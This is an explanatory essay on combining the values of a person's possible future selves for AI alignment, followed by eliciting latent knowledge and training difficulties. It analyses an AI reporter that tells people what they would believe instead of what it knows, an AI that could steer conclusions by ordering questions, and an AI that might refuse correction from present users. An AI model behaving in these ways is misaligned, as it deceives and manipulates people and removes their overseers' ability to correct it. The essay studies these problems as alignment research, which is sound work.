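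One of his examples is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than directing her own work, and the conservation job would suit her. Police work would frustrate her at first, but she expects it to make her value conformity more. It would then suit her very slightly better than the conservation job suits her now. These invented scores fit the story:

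| Whose values | Conservation officer | Police officer |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri as she is now | 7 | 3 |
| Aneri after police training | 5 | 7.5 |

If each career is judged by the Aneri it would produce, police work wins by 7.5 to 7. If both Aneris judge both careers and count equally, conservation wins by 6 to 5.25. Police work wins again if the police-trained Aneri gets more than about 62% of the weight. Pettigrew discusses how to set these weights in the second part of his book, including whether past selves should count and whether nearer selves should count for more.

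He defends weighted averages partly with an argument about distance. Suppose one self cares only about art, another only about family and a third only about work, and each gives her favourite a score of 1 and the other two 0. Taking the median for each item separately gives art, family and work 0 each, so the combined person cares about nothing. Giving each item a third is closer to each self's scores. In general, for any result that isn't a weighted average of the selves' scores, some weighted average is closer to every self's scores. This is a good reason to prefer averages to item-by-item medians, but it doesn't determine which weights to use.

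A theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 also supports averaging. Suppose that a planner and all the people she plans for maximise expected utility, and that she goes along with them whenever they all agree about a gamble. Her scores must then be a weighted average of theirs. But agreement can be misleading when people have different beliefs. Two future Claras might both want her to take a job abroad, one because she thinks it will last a year and wants a short stay, the other because she thinks it is permanent and wants to settle. An honest AI could correct the mistaken belief by telling them how long the contract is, but it couldn't settle a disagreement about whether God exists in the same way.

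Averages also need a common scale. One method Pettigrew considers, the Zero-One Rule, gives each self's worst option a score of 0 and her best a score of 1. This prevents a self from gaining influence by using bigger numbers, but it also hides how much she cares. Suppose one Maya rates staying in teaching at 100 and leaving at 10, while another rates staying at 50 and leaving at 51. After rescaling, the two options tie, although the second Maya barely prefers leaving. If the AI adds prison to the list and both rate it 0, staying wins by 1.98 to 1.1. Whoever draws up the list can therefore change the result by adding an option that neither Maya would choose.

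A vote avoids the problem of scales because it uses only rankings, but it can go round in circles. Suppose three future Claras rank three places to live:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara A | City | Village | Abroad |
| Clara B | Village | Abroad | City |
| Clara C | Abroad | City | Village |

The city beats the village by two votes to one, the village beats going abroad, and going abroad beats the city. If the AI first compares the city with the village and then compares the winner with going abroad, Clara goes abroad. If it starts with the village and going abroad, she ends up in the city. Kenneth Arrow, another economist, proved that with three or more options, any method that uses only rankings and always gives a consistent ranking must either let one voter decide everything, or sometimes ignore a unanimous preference or let a third option affect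 the choice between two others.

The order can matter even when every question has a yes-or-no answer. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) studies decisions in which earlier conclusions constrain later ones. Suppose three selves agree that they should give up meat if and only if animals matter morally and farming harms them. One accepts both conditions. Another accepts only that animals matter, and the third accepts only that farming harms them. If they vote on the conditions first, both pass, and they have to give up meat. If they vote on giving up meat first, it fails two to one, and they must later reject one of the conditions to stay consistent.

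A chain of delegates can behave in the same way if later selves treat earlier conclusions as settled. An AI could then affect what Clara finally concludes by choosing which question she thinks about first, without telling her anything false. The chain is safer if later selves are willing to reopen old questions, but it is then less likely to settle on an answer.

The 2026 commenter's permission to ignore future selves with "crazy beliefs" is sensible, since nobody would want a delusional self to choose her successor. But in the chain, whoever is choosing at the time decides which beliefs are crazy. Most slave owners in 1800 would have said that the man who came to see slavery as an abomination had crazy beliefs. These exclusions also compound. If each delegate drops the 5% of candidates she finds craziest, less than half of the original range is left after 14 steps, and everyone who then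 decides what is crazy comes from that remainder.

A different problem with a mechanical rule, such as dropping the most extreme opinions, is that its answer can depend on whether the AI combines the selves in stages or all at once. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, start from the condition that the result for two groups together should be a weighted average of the results for each group. Suppose three selves score an action 0, 0 and 9. Dropping the highest and lowest scores leaves 0. Another three selves with the same scores also give 0, so any weighted average of the two results is 0. But if the AI combines all six before dropping the highest and lowest, the remaining scores are 0, 0, 0 and 9, which average 2.25.

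Discarding selves because of their history avoids this problem if the same rule applies to every group. An honest AI can report that someone spent a year in a cell or took a drug that damaged her memory, but it can't as easily decide whether a year in a monastery should disqualify her.

### Values and futures that determine each other

The commenter under Byrnes's essay who would combine the values from all of a person's possible paths wants the AI to find a fixed point. At a fixed point, the values select a set of futures, and combining the values from those futures gives the same values again. The AI would look for this point without observing which future actually happens, and would carefully guide the futures using the values it had worked out so far. The commenter says the AI could approximate this by sampling futures or by any other kind of reasoning.

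There can be more than one fixed point. Suppose a woman is deciding what share of her income to give away, from 0 to 1. She has two possible futures, one in which she gives nothing and one in which she gives everything. She counts a future as legitimate if its answer is within 0.6 of her own. If she starts at 0, only the future in which she gives nothing counts, so she stays at 0. Likewise, if she starts at 1, she stays at 1. If she starts at 0.5, both futures count and their average is 0.5, so she stays there too. All three answers are fixed points, and which one she reaches depends on where she starts.

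There may also be no fixed point. Suppose whenever she thinks she should give half or less, she suspects herself of selfishness and trusts only the future in which she gives everything. Whenever she thinks she should give more than half, she suspects somebody has been preaching at her and trusts only the future in which she gives nothing. Whatever answer she reaches, the evidence she trusts supports a different one. This is the same problem that City Clara and Village Clara have, but it arises within one set of values.

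Gradual trust would solve this. If her trust in the generous future falls steadily from complete to none as her own answer rises from 0 to 1, she is consistent at exactly 0.5. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem covers the general case. Roughly, if values vary within fixed limits and small changes in them produce only small changes in the combined result, at least one fixed point exists. It can still be hard to find. In this example, an AI that tried 0.2 would get 0.8, and trying 0.8 would take it back to 0.2.

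Guaranteeing a single answer requires a stronger condition. For example, it is enough if any change in her values changes the combined result by at most 80% as much. There is then exactly one fixed point, and repeated revision approaches it from any starting point. But under this condition her current values can have only a modest effect on which futures count, so most of the standard of legitimacy has to come from elsewhere. If her values have a larger effect, there may be several consistent answers. Letting her early values guide the futures makes several answers more likely, because the AI would be helping to create the futures in which she later endorses those values.

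An AI could choose the first fixed point it reaches from her present values. That would give one answer in many cases, but the answer would again depend on the values she starts with, as it does with the chain.

### From one person's selves to many people's

Many of an AI's most important decisions would affect more than one person. Another commenter under Byrnes's essay imagines a trusted translator who guides a bus full of strangers around Italy on a short trip. The commenter doubts there would be a "true" trip to discover, even if the translator could read every passenger's mind, because Italy is too large and what the group comes to want depends partly on where it has already been.

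Combining each person's selves first can give a different answer from pooling everyone's. Suppose three people each have three possible selves, who vote on an action. Two of the people each have two selves in favour and one against, and the third person's selves are all against. The action passes by two to one if each person casts one vote, following the majority of their selves, but fails by five to four if all nine selves vote together. Pooling also favours people with more possible futures, so a 20-year-old might get far more votes than an 80-year-old. A mean that gives each person the same total weight avoids both problems, but it needs a scale for comparing different people's scores.

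The set of people may also depend on the decision. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will have an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around 40, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She would much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she prefers having had them to having had any other. Averaging over possible Deborahs might handle her own change of mind, but it doesn't tell us what to do about the children, who are different people in the two cases and each have an interest in her choice. Neither child has a say if only people alive today can vote, but if everyone who might exist can vote, the AI has to decide how many possible children to count.

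One person can at least choose her own rule for combining opinions, since the 2026 restatement allows whatever process she would feel comfortable with. Strangers may feel comfortable with different processes, and if they vote on which one to use, they need a rule for counting that vote. Groups often avoid the problem by dividing up the decisions. The passengers could each choose one day of the trip, or split up and meet again at the airport. People can also choose their own homes and careers, but a country has to decide together whether to go to war.

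## Whether an AI could be made to follow such a standard

Even if people agreed on how to combine the opinions of their possible selves, developers would still have to build an AI that acts on the result. That AI would need to answer plain questions truthfully, including questions about worlds that will never exist. It would also have to predict what later delegates would say, and then do what those delegates would like best. An AI could succeed at one of these and fail at the others. For example, it could answer every question perfectly and still use what it knows for its own purposes.

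### Truthful answers

The obvious way to get truthful answers from an AI is to train it to give them. Developers collect questions that people can answer with confidence, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and reward the AI for giving the same answers. In the design that Christiano and colleagues consider, one part of the AI predicts what the camera will show, and a second part, the reporter, uses the first part's internal calculations to answer questions.

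They describe two reporters that this training might produce. A "direct translator" finds where the AI has worked out what happened to the diamond and puts that into words. A "human simulator" takes the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from watching it, and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only in the last of these cases:

| What happens | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
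|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It's there | It's there | It's there |
| The camera catches a thief taking it | It's gone | It's gone | It's gone |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | It's there | It's gone | It's there |

If all the training examples resemble the top two rows, both reporters get full marks, and nobody knows which one the training will produce. If the examples include one like the bottom row, people will label it wrongly, and the direct translator will lose marks for its correct answer. Labelling mistakes therefore favour the human simulator.

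Asking the AI which kind of reporter it has doesn't help. If Ruth asks whether it is telling her what it knows or only what she would believe, a direct translator and a human simulator will both say that it is telling her what it knows. The human simulator will say this because Ruth would conclude it from everything she can see. An AI's own account of its honesty is therefore weak evidence unless there is some other reason to trust it.

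Christiano and colleagues think developers could deal with a few bad labels. They could penalise only answers that people are sure are wrong, have another AI point out what the labellers might have missed, and recheck any example with an unusually large influence on the result. If a reporter needs 10,000 examples to learn to be honest, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should be tolerable. Christiano and colleagues worry more that training could produce the human simulator even if every label is right. This could happen if predicting people's conclusions is simpler than translating the AI's way of representing the world into theirs.

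In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the report, offered prizes for ways round this problem. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win a prize, a proposal had to deal with the counterexamples the judges had listed so far. The judges then described new ones.

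One winning idea used a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the diamond. He raises it faster on each of ten attempts, taking a second on the first and half a second on the next, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. A human simulator would report the diamond missing nine times and then suddenly report it safe. A direct translator's answers would hardly change, so developers could penalise sudden changes. But an AI might store its picture of the world as sentences, and then the direct translator's answers could jump too, because a change as small as adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

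These counterexamples are thought experiments. The judges rejected a method if they could imagine any plausible AI on which it would fail, however unlikely that AI was. Some of the methods might work on real systems, but finding out would take experiments.

### What the impossibility result proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a formal version of this worry. They represent the AI's surroundings as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. In their main example, an AI reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. The developers see the same reports, so they can check an answer about rainfall and reward the AI accordingly. But they have no measurement of sunshine, so their rewards can't depend directly on whether the sun shone.

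An answer is truthful if it matches the world. It is honest if it is the answer the AI itself considers most likely. In symbols, if Y is the quantity in question and P the AI's own probabilities, the answer *y* is honest when, for every other possible answer *y*′:

P(Y = *y* | what the AI observes) ≥ P(Y = *y*′ | what the AI observes)

A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an AI's honest answers are exactly its truthful ones if it is sufficiently capable and has enough information to work out the right answer. This makes rewarding an AI for truthful answers seem promising.

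The difficulty is that the evaluator may make mistakes during training. If those mistakes follow a pattern the AI can learn, any AI that gets the best possible marks under all conditions must reproduce them, saying what the evaluator would believe. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because the AI can't predict them.

The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. For example, an engineer might label pieces of code as correct or faulty and get every label right. One AI learns to recognise faulty code, and another learns to predict the engineer's labels. They give identical answers throughout training and differ only on faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. A training method that depends only on answers, and doesn't favour one AI over another that does equally well, could produce either, so it can't guarantee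 an honest one.

The paper's title is stronger than its result. Friedl and colleagues show that such methods may fail, but they don't estimate how often. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the training method is "indifferent". Real training methods have tendencies of their own, and Christiano and colleagues were looking for one that tends to produce the direct translator. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use evidence from inside the AI as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues recommend research on these methods, along with tests on models in which researchers have hidden some knowledge. Because the researchers know what they hid, they can measure how often a method uncovers it. But planted knowledge may be easier to find than knowledge the model picked up by itself.

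The chain of delegates relies only on narrow elicitation, which is limited to questions with a plain meaning. That limit doesn't exempt it from the theorem, which is about exactly those questions. Friedl and colleagues assume that every question refers unambiguously to something in both the AI's and the developers' pictures of the world. "Is tomorrow's self an impostor?" fits that description well enough. Real narrow elicitation would be harder, because an AI might divide up the world so differently that nothing in its picture corresponds to what the person is asking about.

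The proposal has the AI search for the best-looking tomorrow, so it would tend to pick out situations that fool people, just as it would pick out a tomorrow with a hidden flaw. An AI that told the truth about all the other plans would still have picked one of these situations. The result therefore matters more than it would if such situations were rare and the AI came across them only by chance.

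This kind of honesty also differs in a smaller way from what delegates need. Suppose the AI thinks a woman has a 40% chance of still being in hospital a week after an operation. If she asks where she will be then, the answer it thinks most likely is "at home", which is honest by the definition above. But she needs to know about the 40% chance to decide whether to have the operation. Friedl and colleagues say their definition would have to change for questions about probabilities.

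### Answers about worlds that never happen

People can check some answers by waiting. Friedl and colleagues give the example of astronomers who inferred another planet from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Johann Galle found that planet, Neptune, with a telescope in 1846. Similarly, if an AI tells Clara that she will have eaten by tomorrow evening, she can check then whether it was right.

A person can't check an AI's claims about futures that don't happen. If the AI can take any of 1,000 actions today and any of 1,000 tomorrow, the two days could go a million ways, and only one will happen. But the chain of delegates depends on answers about the others, because each delegate chooses among people from many possible worlds, and cross-world evaluation uses the opinions of the selves in most of those worlds.

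The AI would have to predict, for instance, how someone would answer a question next week if it did one thing now and another thing later. Christiano and colleagues aren't sure that this is reasonable to ask of an AI, but they have some hope because they think any AI that plans far ahead must already consider such possibilities, at least implicitly. That is a fair point, but an AI may consider a possibility implicitly without being able to predict its details. A chess player, for example, often rejects a move at a glance because it looks weak, and she would have to make up an answer if asked where her bishop would have been ten moves later.

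Developers could test some of these predictions by letting the AI choose at random. Suppose Daniel and a thousand other viewers have no preference among four advertisements. The AI could predict how each advertisement would affect them, show each viewer one at random, and a few months later compare its predictions with what happened in each group. Such a test covers only the AI's own choices, and only over periods short enough to wait out.

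The standard is harder to apply to choices other than the one the AI is making now. For its own current choice, the AI has a list of options and a prediction for each, but it has no such list for the marketer who chose Daniel's paperclip advertisement, or for future versions of itself that will face decisions it can't yet describe. Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that their proposal will still have this problem after someone has solved narrow elicitation.

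Part of the trouble may be that the questions are ambiguous. For example, what would have happened to Daniel if the marketer had chosen the coffee advertisement depends on why the marketer chose it. Perhaps a coffee company would have hired the marketer, and Daniel would have seen its advertisements everywhere. Or the marketer might have clicked on the wrong file, noticed, and sent the paperclip advertisement the next day. Daniel might want quite different things in these two cases. Narrow elicitation is only supposed to answer unambiguous questions, so someone has to specify which case they mean before the AI can answer.

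A natural rule is to change as little as possible. Abram Demski suggested a similar rule in a prize-winning proposal for training honest reporters. As the Alignment Research Center describes it, the proposal would make the smallest change to the AI's internal state that alters the reporter's answer to one question, then recalculate everything that depends on that change. But the smallest change to the marketer's decision leaves him wanting as many paperclips as before, so he will probably try again the next day. To protect Daniel, the AI would have to vary what the marketer wants as well as what he does, and someone would have to decide by how much.

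Christiano and colleagues had seen no other approach to AI alignment that depended on such questions for similar reasons, so they couldn't tell whether existing attempts to clarify what "would have happened" means would help them.

### Predicting people who don't exist yet

Predicting the verdict of someone at the end of a decades-long chain seems impossible, so Christiano and colleagues rely on strategy stealing. The AI copies whatever a hostile AI would do to gain power and holds that power until people know what they want.

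The AI needs to look that far ahead only if it has rivals that do. If no AI can gain lasting influence over the future, an aligned AI loses nothing by focusing on the next few years.

Christiano and colleagues extend this argument to the chain. A hostile AI that wants power already has to deal with a long series of successors, because it must plan for later copies of itself that will gather resources for still later copies. Beyond that, an aligned AI would need to understand only what people mean by being safe and how they want to change from one day to the next.

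The comparison works well for resources but less well for values. A paperclip-maximising AI can expect its later copies to want paperclips, so it knows what it is gathering resources for. Human delegates are supposed to change their minds, since there would be little point in consulting them otherwise. The argument therefore relies on resources being useful whatever people turn out to want, but the value of some choices depends on what people turn out to want.

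Suppose a family owns a 400-year-old wood, and a builder offers them £1 million for it. The offer ends tonight, and the AI has to decide on behalf of their later selves. It can't decide just by counting the options each choice leaves open, because the money could buy thousands of things but couldn't buy back the wood. The AI has to guess how much those later selves will care about the wood.

Suppose the family might come to treasure the wood and value it at £20 million, and that otherwise it will be worth £500,000 to them. If the chance that they come to treasure it is 10%, keeping the wood is worth £2.45 million on average, and the AI should refuse the offer. If the chance is 1%, keeping it is worth about £700,000, and the AI should sell. The better choice changes at about 2.6%. To act well, the AI needs a forecast of the family's future values that is accurate enough to distinguish 1% from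 10%, and nobody knows how to check a forecast like that.

An AI could refuse to do anything irreversible. But a rival who accepts offers that require irreversible steps may grow richer and buy whatever a careful family hoped to own, and the proposal depends on careful people staying competitive. The AI is supposed to gain influence and keep options open, but these goals can conflict, and choosing between them requires deciding how much each option matters.

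People may also care how the AI gains influence on their behalf. For example, the most profitable business of 2035 might use millions of simulated workers, with nobody able to tell whether they suffer. Later delegates could close the business, but they couldn't undo what had happened to the workers. Christiano and colleagues would have the AI follow current moral views while it waits. That works for theft or slavery, which most people already condemn, but it gives the AI little guidance on the simulated workers.

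An AI could probably foresee enough about its delegates to keep them alive, free and reasonably wealthy. Its foresight is much less reliable when it has to permanently give up something whose worth nobody knows yet.

### Making the AI want to do it

In one kind of design, developers don't have to give the AI a motive. The system that guards the diamond searches through possible sequences of actions and carries out the one with the highest score. If developers could calculate a score from the delegates' predicted verdicts, the system could use that score instead. Christiano and colleagues also mention that developers could train an AI that acts directly, using a reward based on honest answers. This is closer to how companies train language models, but the AI has to acquire the right aim during training.

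Byrnes doubts that this would work in the systems he studies. He hopes to build AI loosely modelled on the human brain, with one motive like sympathy, which makes it want people to feel good, and another like our concern for other people's approval. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he considers an AI that would move people only towards conclusions they would reach on their own with unlimited time to think. He finds this approach worth considering, but says he has no idea what reward or training environment would produce such an abstract motive.

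He was writing about idealised reflection, but a chain of delegates is at least as abstract. In his exchange with Harms, Byrnes explains that his promising methods work only for goals that are simple and concrete, are closely tied to people's feelings, or have a right answer that someone can calculate. Wanting a person to smile might be such a goal, but wanting what her ten-thousandth delegate would want clearly isn't.

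Byrnes repeatedly declines to comment on language models, and only part of his complaint seems to apply to them. A language model can already discuss abstract aims, so a developer could describe the chain to it in a paragraph and get back a sensible explanation, but the model could explain the aim without having it. Friedl and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't depend on the AI being brain-like. If two goals call for the same behaviour during training, a training method that doesn't favour either may produce an AI that competently pursues the wrong one in new situations.

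This problem is especially bad for the chain because nobody can train an AI on the final delegate's actual verdicts. Developers would have to use substitutes, such as ratings by people today who try to imagine what wiser selves would say. A model whose only goal was to match the raters' opinions would then score perfectly. It would differ from the intended model only when later delegates disagreed with the raters, but that possible disagreement is the reason for consulting later delegates. Demski's three-month panels would supply some real verdicts, but none from people who have thought for 30 years.

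The commenter who favoured telling an AI not to manipulate its user thinks that an AI that mainly wants to follow instructions would also be easier to build than one with values of its own. With the second kind, developers would have to make sure that its wish to avoid manipulation outranked its other wishes. Anthropic's relative success in training values into its models had led him to begin doubting that instruction-following was much easier to instil, but the discussion pushed him back towards his earlier view.

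Perhaps a user could instruct such an AI to follow the chain, but this would bring back the conflict over Daniel's paperclip factory. Daniel couldn't correct the AI unless he could cancel the instruction, but then the chain would protect him only until he no longer wanted it to. Byrnes raises a similar worry that an AI serving people's idealised conclusions might refuse correction from their present selves. If the developers had made a mistake in the chain, that refusal could be disastrous.

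### Later doubts about the sketch

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would make significant progress on eliciting latent knowledge, or at least clearly understand why it was hard. They also hoped to discuss the chain of delegates later in much more detail. The commenter who restated the proposal in 2026, under *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, believed that the report's appendix was still the organisation's only published work on avoiding manipulation in this way.

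The commenter who recalled Lukas Finnveden's doubts about the sketch thinks Eric Neyman may also have worked further on the problem. The commenter reported the doubts from memory and gave no reasons for them. Finnveden might have been worried about counterfactual questions, how to weight the different selves, or something else. His reported doubts are close to what Christiano and colleagues wrote. They called the averaging their best current guess and said it would take much more work to find out whether it was viable.
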